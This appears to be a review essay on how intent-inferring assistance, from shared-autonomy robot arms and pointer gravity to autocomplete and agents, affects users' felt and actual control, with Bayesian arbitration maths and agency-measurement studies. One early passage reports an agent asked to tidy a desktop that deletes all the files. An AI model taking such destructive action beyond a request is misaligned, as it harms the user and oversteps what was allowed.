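# Does AI assistance that infers intent erode users' sense of control and authorship?

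## What intent-inferring assistance is, and what there is to lose

Intent-inferring assistance estimates what a person is trying to do while they are still doing it, then does part of it for them. A mouse pointer with "gravity" is about the simplest case. Coyle, Moore and colleagues built one for *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, a study of how much control people feel when a computer helps. Two targets appear, one to the left of the pointer and one to the right. The person picks either and starts moving, and the software adds a pull toward the nearer target, so the pointer arrives sooner than it would by hand alone. The person chose the target and set off toward it, but the software covered some of the distance, so it is unclear who hit it. The software would also have pulled toward the wrong target if the hand had slipped that way.

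Robotics has the longest history of this kind of help, which it calls shared autonomy or shared control. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace it to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where engineers built systems that took an operator's inputs, inferred the task and adjusted the commands to fit. Of the 195 recent papers in their review, the largest group (49) deals with assistive robots, such as arms for people who cannot use their own. Some people use wheelchair-mounted arms every day, according to *Breathe with Me* (2025), which also warns that more help from the robot can improve performance while reducing the user's sense of agency. The experiments tend to be small. In Hagenow and colleagues' sample, 41 papers had fewer than two participants, and the median among studies with more than two was ten.

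A brain-computer interface, a device that turns recorded brain activity into commands or words, needs such help more than a joystick does, because the raw signal is usually too coarse to finish a task. Phone keyboards and email programs similarly infer what a user wants to write when they suggest the rest of a sentence, as do coding tools when they suggest the next lines of a program. Agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks on a computer, often have very little information about what the user wants. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a guide to the company's rules for its models, an agent with an incomplete request should fill in the details itself while controlling the side effects. In OpenAI's (2025) example of how this goes wrong, a user asks an assistant to clean up the desktop, and it deletes all the files. To prevent this, the company says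 the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask.

### Inferring the goal

Most shared-autonomy systems first predict the user's intent, then arbitrate between that prediction and the user's own input. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) calls these two steps prediction and arbitration.

Prediction often means Bayes' rule. Let g be a goal and u something the person does, such as a push on the mouse. Then

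$$P(g \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the push. P(u | g) is the likelihood, the chance of that push if the person wants g. The result is the probability of the goal after the push, which roboticists call the system's belief in g.

Take target A on the left and target B on the right, equally likely at the start. Suppose each push goes toward A with probability 0.8 if the person wants A, and with probability 0.2 if the person wants B, since people slip and overcorrect. After one push toward A, belief in A is

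$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.80$$

That 0.80 becomes the prior for the next push, and a second push toward A lifts it to 0.94.

Now suppose that the person rarely wants A, and that the system, based on past use, starts its belief in A at 0.05. The hand makes the same movements. Belief in A rises to 0.17, then 0.46, then 0.77, so the system needs three movements before it rates A as more likely than not. If the prior is accurate, this is the best estimate available, and over many trials it will be right more often than an estimate that ignores the prior. But its errors fall mostly on the occasions when the person wants something unusual, which may be when control matters most to them.

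The 0.8 has to come from somewhere. Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, who worked with a joystick and a six-jointed assistive arm, used a model of human action called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(u \mid s, g) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s, u))$$

Here s is the robot's current position, Q scores the action as a step toward g, and β sets how reliably the person picks good actions. With β at zero, every push is equally likely whatever the goal, so the system learns nothing from it. With a large β, a single push is nearly enough to identify the goal. The 0.8 and 0.2 above correspond to a difference of about 1.4 in βQ between the two directions. An impairment, an awkward joystick or an obstacle can make a person's movements look less rational, so Jain and Argall fitted β to data from a pilot experiment.

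People also change their minds, so Jain and Argall assumed a 10% chance at each step that the goal had switched. This moves some probability back to the less likely goals between movements. In the example, the probability of the unusual wish would rise faster, reaching 0.17, 0.56 and 0.83 after one, two and three pushes. But when the first guess was right, its probability would rise slightly more slowly. From even odds, two pushes would bring belief in A to 0.92 instead of 0.94.

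### Combining the commands

Early systems handled the second step with a switch. As *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) recounts, control often passed from the person to the machine according to confidence in the inferred intent. Many later systems blend the two commands continuously:

output = alpha × machine command + (1 − alpha) × user command

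At alpha = 0 the user has full control, and at alpha = 1 the machine does. Some papers define it the other way round. In *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), which covers a brain-controlled robot arm, alpha is the user's share of control, so a high value means little help.

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that confidence in the prediction should determine the blend, and many designers have followed them. Jain and Argall measured confidence by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. The machine gives no help when the gap is below 0.30. Alpha then rises with the gap until it reaches its cap of 0.70 at a gap of 0.90. Their printed formula overshoots the cap, so the figures below use a straight line from 0 to 0.70, which is presumably what they meant. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition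 in Shared Autonomy*, set their cap at 0.8 because earlier work had found that users like to stay in control and correct the robot.

When the odds start even, this rule gives alpha values of 0, 0.35 and 0.68 as the pushes toward A accumulate, and the person never meets resistance. The result is different when the person wants something unusual. Suppose the person always pushes toward A at full speed, and the machine also commands full speed toward whichever target it currently rates as more likely.

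| Pushes toward A so far | Belief in A | Machine pulls toward | Alpha | Pointer's motion on the next push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | B | 0.70 | 0.40 of full speed, toward B |
| 1 | 0.17 | B | 0.41 | 0.18 of full speed, toward A |
| 2 | 0.46 | neither | 0 | full speed, toward A |
| 3 | 0.77 | A | 0.28 | full speed, toward A |

On the first push, the pointer goes the wrong way even though the user is pushing as hard as the mouse allows, because any machine share of control above one half outweighs an equal and opposite push. Capping that share at 0.7 or 0.8 therefore doesn't guarantee that the user wins a disagreement. The user recovers here because the system also treats each push as evidence of what they want. Jain and Argall started their system from even odds, so this lopsided case is an illustration, not one of their results.

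The problem is worse when the user's goal is missing from the system's list. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so the system can assign a high probability to one of them even when the user wants none of them. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) measures how well the most likely goal explains the user's input and raises the user's share of control when the fit is poor. The brain-controlled arm has a cruder safeguard, which raises the user's share whenever the user's and the system's commands differ greatly, so that the user can break away from the assistance.

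A machine that is confident about the user's goal may also be unable to reach it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that the blend of user and robot control should depend on the robot's confidence in itself as well as in the user. In a study by Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, twelve people used a small robot arm to move and stack objects, half the time under conditions outside the robot's training. With no help, they succeeded in 83% of trials. Success fell to 44% when the robot's share of control depended only on confidence about intent, and to 10% with a fixed half-and-half blend. Du and colleagues call this over-helping. With their own rule, which also lowers the robot's share when its planned movements are inconsistent with one another, success reached 92%. The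 unassisted trials always came first, so practice may explain some of the gain from 83% to 92%, but it can't explain the two drops, since it should have raised success there too.

Some systems start helping before they are confident of the user's goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), the robot looks for the action with the lowest expected remaining cost across all the goals the user might have. If the two possible targets both lie to the north, it can start moving north at once. Users finished faster and with less input than under the usual predict-then-blend method, but their ratings were mixed. They described a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly.

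### Deciding and carrying out

In all these designs, the person is supposed to decide and the machine helps carry out the decision. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, illustrates these two levels with someone who clicks a button on a travel website to arrange a trip abroad. Controlling the finger is different from controlling the trip, and a machine can take over much of the first while leaving the second to the person.

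Alpha measures only the first. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) had 24 people play a game of popping bubbles with a fast-moving ball. In one condition, called guided autonomy, the system fully controlled the ball's motion. The arrow keys only changed its estimate of which bubble the player was after, so players could still influence where the ball went but could not steer it directly. They popped more bubbles this way than when control was split evenly or when they had no assistance.

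The line between the two kinds of help is easy to cross, though. If the software moves the pointer to B when the person wanted A, it has in effect made the decision. Other systems intervene at an intermediate level by design. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* describes a wheelchair that combines the driver's input with its own to select the next nearby point to head for, instead of mixing motor commands. With text, the line can disappear. Someone who types "I think the new policy is" and accepts the suggested ending may have had no ending in mind, in which case the software supplied an intention because there was none to infer.

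### What a person can lose

Felt control, or the sense of agency, is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) distinguish the feeling of agency, which is immediate and needs no reflection, from the judgement of agency, a considered answer to a question such as "did you do that?" Both can be wrong. Haggard describes people feeling that they did something they did not do, and people doing something without feeling responsible for it.

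Actual control is how much the outcome would have differed if the person had wanted or done something different. A single success can't establish it, because the same outcome might have occurred anyway. Empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how strongly a person's choices can influence what happens next, quantifies a related idea. A person can have both felt and actual control, either one without the other, or neither.

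| Felt control | Actual control | Without an assistant | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Opening a window to cool a room | The pointer steadies a shaky hand on its way to the target the person chose |
| yes | no | Betting more on a gamble one starts oneself, at unchanged odds | The person wants B, and the pointer would have gone to B whatever they did |
| no | yes | Moving the pointer on a Ouija board and feeling that it moves by itself | The robot arm fetches the cup the person wanted, by a path they never commanded |
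| no | no | A string pulls one's finger down onto a key | The pointer travels to B while the person pushes toward A |

Coyle and colleagues mention the gamblers and the Ouija board, which they group with facilitated communication. In that practice, a helper steadies the hand of a person who cannot speak as they type together, and the helper can choose the words without noticing. Among the assisted cases, the one in the second row is the hardest to detect. The task succeeds, and the user is content and would rate their control highly on a questionnaire, so the loss appears only when the user wants A.

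Psychological ownership is the feeling that a product, such as a text, is one's own. Authorship is being the source of what an action or text expresses. A person can feel authorship, claim it publicly or actually have it. A politician who delivers a speechwriter's speech claims authorship publicly and may come to feel it, although the words and perhaps some of the thoughts came from someone else. A writing assistant can put anyone in the same position, except that there is no speechwriter who knows where the words came from.

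Responsibility concerns who must answer for the result. Haggard points out that legal systems often assume that people act voluntarily and feel agency over the outcomes they could predict. But a verdict is other people's judgement, and a court can convict a defendant who felt they had no control. The user of the pointer could likewise be held responsible for a click they felt they didn't control. If the button at B deletes a file, the computer's log will record the user's click but probably not the pull.

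## How the feeling of control arises, and what each theory predicts about assistance

When software pulls on a pointer, the person holding the mouse still has some sense of how much of the motion was theirs. Psychologists have explained that sense in two main ways. One is that it comes from the motor system, which predicts the results of its own commands and registers when they turn out differently. The other is that people infer after an event that they caused it, much as they infer that one billiard ball set another rolling. The evidence for both is good enough that many researchers now combine them, but the two explanations make different predictions about some kinds of assistance.

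### Predicting the result of a movement

The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz wondered why the world seems to stay still when the eyes move. He argued that the brain uses its command to the eye muscles to predict how the image on the retina will shift, and subtracts that shift before it reaches awareness. The comparator model extends this idea to action in general. As Haggard sets it out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it has these steps:

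1. The brain issues a motor command, such as a push of the mouse to the left.
2. A copy of the command, the efference copy, goes to an internal model of the thing the person is moving.
3. The internal model predicts the result.
4. The senses supply the actual result.
5. The brain subtracts one from the other. If nothing is left over, the person feels that they made the movement. If there is a mismatch, they feel less control, or feel that something else was responsible.

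*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) explains that the brain also compares its prediction with the goal before any feedback arrives, so it can correct a bad movement early. That comparison serves motor control, while the one in step 5 is thought to produce the sense of agency. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that distort feedback. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) reviews experiments in which people moved a joystick and watched a virtual hand. When experimenters rotated the virtual hand's path, people became more likely to attribute the movement to someone else. Delays had a similar effect.

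Suppose a push of the mouse normally moves the pointer 100 pixels, and pointer gravity adds 20, creating a mismatch of 20 pixels. If the same push has moved the pointer anywhere from 80 to 120 pixels in the past, the person will probably feel nothing unusual. The internal model also learns, and Haggard notes that it can model a machine as well as an eye or a limb. After a week with this pointer, the brain might predict 120 pixels. The mismatch would then be gone, even though the software was adding as much movement as before, and switching it off would feel like a loss of control.

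Some researchers doubt that people feel the mismatch itself. Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, in *Vicarious Agency*, recount a 1963 experiment in which people drew a line while watching the experimenter's hand in a mirror, believing it was their own gloved hand. When the hand they saw veered to the right, they steered their own to the left to compensate, and did not discover the trick. Their motor systems had evidently registered an error without giving them the feeling that someone else was drawing. Haggard notes that the comparator's output is zero when everything goes as predicted, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of control. *The feeling of agency hypothesis* questions the evidence that these mechanisms produce any distinctive feeling at all.

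The answer also depends on whether the question is about the movement of the hand or the pointer. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, point out that the comparator model grew out of experiments on the sensations of one's own movements, whereas most agency experiments concern events in the outside world. Pointer gravity doesn't alter the hand's movement, so a user can feel normal control over the hand and still be unsure about their control over the pointer.

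### Inferring the cause afterwards

In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley imagine someone looking at a tree on a windless day. Each time the person thinks that a certain branch is about to move, it moves. Before long, they would feel that they were moving it. Wegner and Wheatley argue that people come to feel they move their own arms in much the same way. People feel that they caused an event when a thought about it came shortly before (priority), the thought fits what happened (consistency), and there is no other obvious cause (exclusivity).

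In their best-known test, a student and an accomplice of the experimenters rested their fingers on a board on top of a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small toys. The student heard words through headphones, such as "swan". On some trials, the accomplice steered the cursor to the swan and stopped it there. Students rated from 0 to 100 how much they had intended each stop. Ratings averaged 52 for these forced stops and 56 for stops the accomplice didn't force. Ratings of forced stops were higher when the student heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or one second after.

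The effect of timing was modest. The accomplice could not always force the stop, so each timing had usable ratings from only 27 to 40 of the 51 students. The students' own hands were also on the board and moving, so some of them may have been claiming a share in a joint movement, which would have been largely accurate.

*Vicarious Agency* removes that complication. Thirty-three students stood in front of a mirror with their arms at their sides, while someone hidden behind them reached forward so that the arms appeared where the student's own would be. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who heard each instruction ("wave hello with your right hand") as the arms carried it out rated their control and will over the arms at 3.00 on average, compared with 2.05 for those who heard no instructions. The students were not moving, so a comparator had no command to use. But 3.00 is still below the middle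 of the scale, so it doesn't show an ordinary sense of control.

Exclusivity can also make people disown what they did. In another experiment that Wegner and Wheatley describe, people answered easy yes-or-no questions by pressing keys, with an accomplice's fingers resting on theirs. They believed they were sensing the accomplice's tiny muscle movements, but the accomplice heard no questions and made no relevant movements. People answered 87% of the questions correctly and gave the accomplice 37% of the credit. If this carries over to software, an assistant could reduce a user's sense of control even when it is switched off, as long as the user thinks it is on.

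### Combining the cues

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, argue that each explanation covers a different stage. The feeling of agency comes first and arises mainly from motor and sensory signals. A judgement of agency may follow, which also draws on beliefs, context and social norms. The comparator can't explain the judgement. In Moore's example, a person alone in a room acts and gets an unexpected result. The mismatch suggests that they didn't cause it, but they may still conclude that they did, since nobody else was there. Wegner's account has difficulty explaining the feeling, because even crickets distinguish sensations they cause themselves from those with outside causes, and they presumably don't reason about causes. *Narrators and comparators* (2007) proposes a similar division, in which low-level comparators explain the experience and a person's story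 about themselves helps to explain the judgement.

Synofzik and colleagues add that the brain weights each cue by its reliability. They take the idea from research on how people perceive objects, where the usual rule divides each cue's estimate by its variance:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{a_1/\sigma_1^2 + a_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Each a is one cue's estimate of the person's own share in an event, from 0 to 1, and each σ² is the variance of that estimate. Suppose the estimate from the pointer's motion is 0.4, because the pointer moved more than the hand's movement would explain, and the estimate from the result, a hit on the intended target, is 1.0. If the motion cue has a quarter of the variance of the result cue, it gets a weight of 0.8, and the combined estimate is 0.52. For someone with a tremor, whose movements are hard to predict, the variances might be reversed, and the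 same help would then produce an estimate of 0.88.

Synofzik and colleagues put no such numbers on agency, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the people who need the most help would also be the readiest to feel that a successful assisted action was their own. An experiment that Moore describes gives the general idea some support. It measured intentional binding, the perceived shortening of the time between an action and its effect. When a key press was very likely to cause a tone, binding appeared even on trials without the tone, so prediction was enough. When the tone was less likely, binding appeared only if it sounded. The theory's weakness is that researchers can choose weights afterwards to fit almost any result unless they measure each cue's reliability separately.

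### What choosing adds

Felt control also depends on what happens before the action. In an experiment that Chambon and colleagues review, people pressed a left or right key to match an arrow, just after another arrow had flashed too briefly for them to see. A coloured patch then appeared. People reported more control over the colour when the hidden arrow had pointed to the key they pressed, although they had no more influence over it. They were also faster on those trials, which might have explained the result. To rule this out, Chambon and Haggard changed the timing until a matching hidden arrow made people slower and less accurate. People still reported more control when the arrow matched. Chambon and colleagues call this a convenient illusion, because in everyday life people who know at once what to do usually get what they want. A good suggestion may work as the hidden arrow did, by making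 one option come to mind easily.

The number of options also affects the sense of control. Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, gave people one, three or seven buttons to choose from. Every button produced the same tone, so the choice didn't affect the outcome. Overall binding was still strongest with seven buttons, though only the difference between seven and one was statistically significant in the analysis of 23 people. In *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, Barlas and Kopp (2018) had people press arrow keys, after which an arrow appeared on the screen that matched the key half the time. Control ratings rose from 3.32 to 3.87 on a six-point scale as the options went from one to four. A matching arrow had about three times as large an effect, raising ratings from 2.80 to 4.40.

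Barlas and Kopp expected, from the theory of weighted cues, that choice would matter more when the arrow failed to match. Instead, the two effects simply added together. But an earlier experiment with hidden arrows found that an easy choice helped more when the outcome was unexpected, so the question is still open.

Based on these findings, an assistant's suggestion should raise felt control by making one option easier to choose. But it may also lead the person to consider fewer options, which should lower felt control.

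### Four kinds of help

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a chain from intention to action to effect, and the theories differ mainly in which part of it they draw on. The predictions below are derived from the theories, which were not built with assistants in mind. In the first three rows, the person has chosen a target and started moving. In the last row, the machine picks the target and the person carries out or accepts its choice.

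| Help | Comparator | Wegner's inference | Weighted cues, two steps | Ease and range of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right target, unnoticed | No loss if the pull is within normal error | No loss, perhaps a gain from more success | No loss, perhaps a gain | No change |
| Right target, noticed | Loss if the motion is unexpected, fading with practice | Loss, because there is a rival cause | Feeling may hold while judgement falls | No change |
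| Wrong target | Loss | Loss | Loss in both | No change, since the choice came earlier |
| Machine chooses the target | No loss if the action goes as expected | Loss if the machine looks like the cause | Feeling may hold, judgement depends on beliefs about who chose | Loss from fewer options, gain from an easier choice |

The theories agree most about help toward the wrong target. The person doesn't expect the motion and the result doesn't match what they had in mind, so they should feel that something has gone wrong. This feeling is unpleasant but useful, because it gives them a reason to resist the help.

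Wegner's account and the comparator model make different predictions about correct help that the user notices. On Wegner's account, knowing that the computer is pulling the pointer should reduce felt control, even if the pointer moves as expected. On the comparator model, only the motion matters. Pagliari and colleagues cite an experiment in which felt control rose with performance even when people knew that the computer caused the improvement. That counts against a strict reading of Wegner's exclusivity principle, but Wegner could answer that success also made the results more consistent with what people had in mind.

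When the machine chooses, the comparator has almost no mismatch to detect, because someone who clicks "accept" expects the suggested words to appear, and they do. On Wegner's account, a user could easily take a suggestion for their own thought if it comes a second or two before they accept it, the interval that worked best in the cursor experiment. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) study a deliberate version of this in magicians' forcing techniques, which can leave a spectator with an illusion of control. But Wegner and Wheatley also suggest that people under hypnosis lose the feeling of will because, after many instructions, their own thoughts start to seem like echoes of the hypnotist's. A user who accepts one visible suggestion after another might lose the feeling of will in the same way.

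### Why correct help can hide a loss of control

Every theory predicts that people will still feel in control when assistance is correct and they don't notice it. In each theory, the feeling comes from events that occurred, such as the command, the earlier thought, the ease of choosing and the result. Actual control also depends on what would have happened if the person had wanted something else, which they never see.

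Suppose a person is aiming at one of two targets, A or B, and without help hits the one they want 80% of the time and the other one 20% of the time. Their chance of hitting A is 0.80 when they want A and 0.20 when they want B. The difference, 0.60, is a rough measure of how much the person's intention affects the outcome. If an assistant always pulls hard toward A, the chance of hitting A might rise to 0.99 when they want A and 0.90 when they want B, which reduces the difference to 0.09. Yet if they want A nine times in ten, their overall success rate rises from 80% to 90%.

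An assistant that inferred the goal correctly could bring the chances to 0.99 and 0.01, a difference of 0.98, so correct help can greatly increase actual control. But whenever the person wants A, the two assistants behave alike and should feel alike. Haggard reports that the few studies of more complex situations typically find a stronger sense of agency when actions and outcomes are more closely correlated. Someone who often wanted B would therefore probably notice the problem, while someone who wanted B once a month might think their hand had slipped.

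### Authorship as knowledge

Some philosophers would object that authorship is not a feeling. G. E. M. Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, and that agents have a special kind of knowledge of what they are doing, called practical knowledge. Zhang and Varshney's *Conceptualizing Agency* applies her account to AI tools through three criteria. People who act intentionally know that they are performing the action, know it without observing themselves, and need no observation to explain why they are doing it.

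Their example is a man drawing a robot. He knows, without having to watch his hand, that he is moving the pencil to draw a robot. Then he has an AI tool generate the robot's arm. Asked why he shaded it that way, he can only answer that this is how the AI rendered it. He learned about the shading by looking, as anyone else would, so he didn't shade the arm intentionally, however much in control he felt. A technical explanation of the system wouldn't necessarily help, because it might not give a reason connected to what he was trying to draw.

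This argument implies a different classification of assistants from the comparator model. A jerky pointer may feel terrible, but its user still knows that they are clicking A and why, whereas someone who accepts a smooth sentence completion may be unable to explain the words even if the process felt fine.

People often act without knowing the whole plan, as when a sailor hauls a rope because the captain said so. Zhang and Varshney reply that the sailor can defer to the captain, who knows the reason, but that a user can't defer to an AI in this way because it isn't conscious. This is the weaker part of their case, because it depends on a disputed claim about machine consciousness and because users may not need anyone to defer to. Zhang and Varshney accept that a painter can explain the unpredictable bleed of watercolour through technique, and an experienced user might explain a tool's habits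 in the same way. Users who can't say why the software suggested a sentence can still say why it is in their text, but only if they read it and kept it for a reason.

A high control rating doesn't prove that the work is the user's own, but defenders of the experiments can reply that these were never meant to measure authorship in this sense. Felt control is worth studying in its own right. Pagliari and colleagues, for instance, link a weaker sense of agency to poorer monitoring of errors. Defenders can add that sincere answers to "Why?" are sometimes wrong. The people who credited the accomplice with 37% of their answers were mistaken about what they were doing. A follower of Anscombe would say that they lacked practical knowledge. That may be right, but distinguishing such knowledge from a confident guess also requires an experiment, such as secretly changing what the assistant contributes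 and checking whether users' explanations change with it.

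## Measuring the feeling of control

Most researchers who study felt control in human-computer interaction ask people to rate it. *Whose mind is it anyway?* (Villa, Barth and colleagues, 2025) screened 434 articles in the field and reviewed the 27 that dealt with agency in technologies meant to extend human abilities. Most of the 27 relied on self-reports, commonly a single question with seven possible answers. Only two used an objective measure. Coyle and colleagues asked people to judge the timing of events, and another team recorded brain activity. None of these methods is meant to measure how much control people actually have.

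### Asking people

The wording of the question matters. In *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022) asked people who had played a simple shooting game how far they agreed that they had been in control of the movements, how much control they had felt, and how much it felt as if their tap or press had made the spaceship shoot. With pointer gravity, the answers to these questions might differ, because a user could be sure that their click opened a file and still doubt that they controlled the pointer's path to it.

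The Sense of Agency Scale, which Tapal and colleagues published in 2017, measures people's general beliefs about their control. Its items form two factors, positive agency (the sense of being in charge of what one does) and negative agency (the sense of being helpless or of acting without intending to). Because the items concern life in general, the scale is better suited to comparing people than to comparing two versions of a pointer. It could help show, for instance, whether people who usually feel less in control react differently to assistance.

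A rating is a judgement of agency, so people's beliefs about the machine and about their own success can affect it. In Bergström and colleagues' game, hit rates correlated weakly (0.22) with ratings of the degree of control, and answers to the other two control questions did not correlate with hit rate. The higher ratings may have been accurate, because someone who hits more targets may well have had better control over when they fired. But an assistant can raise the hit rate by itself, and then a higher rating may reflect the machine's success.

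### Timing an action and its effect

Researchers can use intentional binding to study the feeling of control without mentioning it to participants. People press a button, hear a beep a moment later, and report when each happened. In 2002, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras found that the press and the beep seem closer together when people press voluntarily.

One procedure uses a Libet clock, a small clock on a screen whose hand goes round once every 2,560 ms. Participants press the button whenever they like and report where the hand was at the press or at the beep. On other trials they press without causing a beep, or hear a beep without pressing, which gives a baseline for each event. Let the error be the perceived time minus the actual time. Then

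$$\text{action binding} = \text{error}_{\text{press with beep}} - \text{error}_{\text{press alone}}$$

$$\text{outcome binding} = \text{error}_{\text{beep alone}} - \text{error}_{\text{beep after press}}$$

$$\text{total binding} = \text{action binding} + \text{outcome binding}$$

Suppose someone places a lone press 10 ms too early, and a press that causes a beep 5 ms too late. Action binding is 15 ms. If they place a lone beep 20 ms too late and a beep they caused 15 ms too early, outcome binding is 35 ms, and the total is 50 ms. (Coyle and colleagues define the error as actual minus perceived time, but their formulas only give positive binding with the definition used here.)

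Their first experiment compared pressing a button with tapping the forearm, where a contact microphone detected the tap. A beep always followed 250 ms later. Each participant made 320 judgements in about 70 minutes. Bergström and colleagues later repeated the comparison.

| Experiment | Input | Action binding (ms) | Outcome binding (ms) | Total binding (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle and colleagues, 18 people analysed | Button | 6.81 | 36.11 | 42.92 |
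| Coyle and colleagues, 18 people analysed | Skin | 29.66 | 79.82 | 109.47 |
| Bergström and colleagues, 21 people analysed | Button | 17.68 | 36.60 | 54.28 |
| Bergström and colleagues, 21 people analysed | Skin | 25.01 | 70.52 | 95.53 |

In Coyle and colleagues' experiment, the 250 ms gap seemed to shrink to about 207 ms with the button and 141 ms with the skin. Fifteen of the 18 people showed more binding with the skin. Bergström and colleagues also tried a laptop touchpad, to check whether the difference came from tapping instead of pressing. Binding with the touchpad was only 41.32 ms, which makes that explanation unlikely.

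Coyle and colleagues concluded that people feel more agency when they use their skin as the input. But someone who taps their own arm feels the contact in both the finger and the arm, so they may simply know more precisely when the tap happened. If the brain weights timing cues by their reliability, a more precisely timed tap should shift the perceived time of the beep further towards the tap. This shift, called outcome binding, accounts for most of the difference between skin and button in both experiments. In Coyle and colleagues' results, however, the perceived time of the tap also moved further towards the beep, which this explanation doesn't predict.

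The other procedure, interval estimation, is quicker. People estimate how many milliseconds passed between the action and its effect. Coyle and colleagues used it for their pointer experiment because people don't have to watch a clock. But the method can't separate action binding from outcome binding, and researchers generally consider it less robust.

Measuring binding also requires a comparison condition because, as *The sense of agency in near and far space* points out, the raw error in an estimate is not a measure of binding. In an experiment by Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, people who watched a virtual button press itself estimated the delay before a tone at 308 ms on average, 159 ms less than the true average of 467 ms. When they pressed the button themselves, the average estimate was 271 ms, so binding was only the additional 37 ms of underestimation. The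 pointer experiment had no condition without an action, so its results can show differences between levels of assistance but not how much binding there was at any level.

### What binding measures

Suzuki and colleagues (2019) asked whether binding requires an intention. *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), the research team's account on NeuroBanter, describes the set-up. Volunteers wore a headset that showed a virtual hand and a button. In one condition, they pressed the button and felt the press through a stimulator on the finger. In another, the button moved down by itself. In the crucial condition, they kept still while the virtual hand pressed the button, and they felt the same touch on the finger.

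Binding was about as strong when people watched the hand press the button as when they pressed it themselves, and in both cases it was stronger than when the button pressed itself. Yet in a follow-up experiment, people reported more agency when they did the pressing. Binding did not reflect this difference in felt control, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses it as a measure of felt control.

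Suzuki and colleagues suggested that the brain makes any events it takes to be causally related seem closer together in time, an effect called binding. Earlier experiments, summarised by Wiesing and Zimmermann, are consistent with this. Buehner and Humphreys found no binding when people acted intentionally but didn't cause the outcome, and Buehner found binding when a machine was the cause. If this view is right, an assistant could override what a user wants without reducing binding, as long as the user's click still reliably made something happen.

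Wiesing and Zimmermann set out to defend the original interpretation. They ran three versions of Suzuki and colleagues' experiment, with 26 people in each, and obtained these average estimates of the delay. A lower estimate means more binding.

| Version | Person pressed | Person watched a hand press | Button pressed itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal delays grouped together | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
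| Delays in random order | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| Random order, with each person's own recorded hand movements | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

Each time, people gave clearly shorter estimates when they pressed the button than when they watched. Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that the original result came from people's estimates drifting towards the middle of the range, but grouping the delays didn't measurably reduce that drift. They now suspect that the hand-tracking camera in the original study was responsible, though this is a guess.

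Their results show that pressing a button differs from watching, but not that intention causes the difference, because a person who presses a button also moves a hand and feels it move. To separate intention from movement, *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* compared voluntary movements, passive movements and outside events, all roughly equally predictable. Estimates were shorter for both kinds of movement than for outside events, but no shorter for voluntary movements than for passive ones. So Wiesing and Zimmermann may have measured an effect of the hand's movement rather than of intention.

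*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 studies, gives the defenders broader support. Action binding was modest and outcome binding large, and both were stronger for more voluntary actions. However, outcome binding also depended on the length of the delay, whether the outcome was pleasant, and which sense detected it. Total binding is mostly outcome binding, which made up 84% of the total for the button and 73% for the skin in Coyle and colleagues' experiment. So an assistant that led to more pleasant results might change total binding without changing the user's control. Action binding looks like the cleaner sign of a voluntary action, but the effect is small and takes many trials to measure.

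Experiments published in 2026 add doubts about reliability. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues tested people online with delays from 200 to 2,600 ms. Some participants typed an estimate of the delay, and others reproduced it by pressing a key twice. The two methods gave different and often opposite patterns. With typed estimates, delays of 1,000 to 1,800 ms seemed longer to people who acted than to people who watched, the reverse of binding. Silver and colleagues partly blame their comparison condition, in which the on-screen press happened instantly, whereas a real press begins with a finger movement. But both methods used that condition, so it doesn't readily explain why their results differed.

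In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, Mariano and colleagues (2026) had people switch on a virtual lightbulb with active or passive hand movements. In one of their two experiments, they too found the reverse of binding, at delays of 400 and 600 ms. They took this to mean that participants had no implicit sense of agency, but it could equally mean that the measure had failed.

If binding and ratings measured the same feeling, people who scored high on one should tend to score high on the other. Bergström and colleagues cite experiments by Dewey and Knoblich and by Saito and colleagues that found no such correlation. Even binding scores from the clock and from interval estimation may not correlate with each other. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 experiment by Siebertz and Jansen in which they did not.

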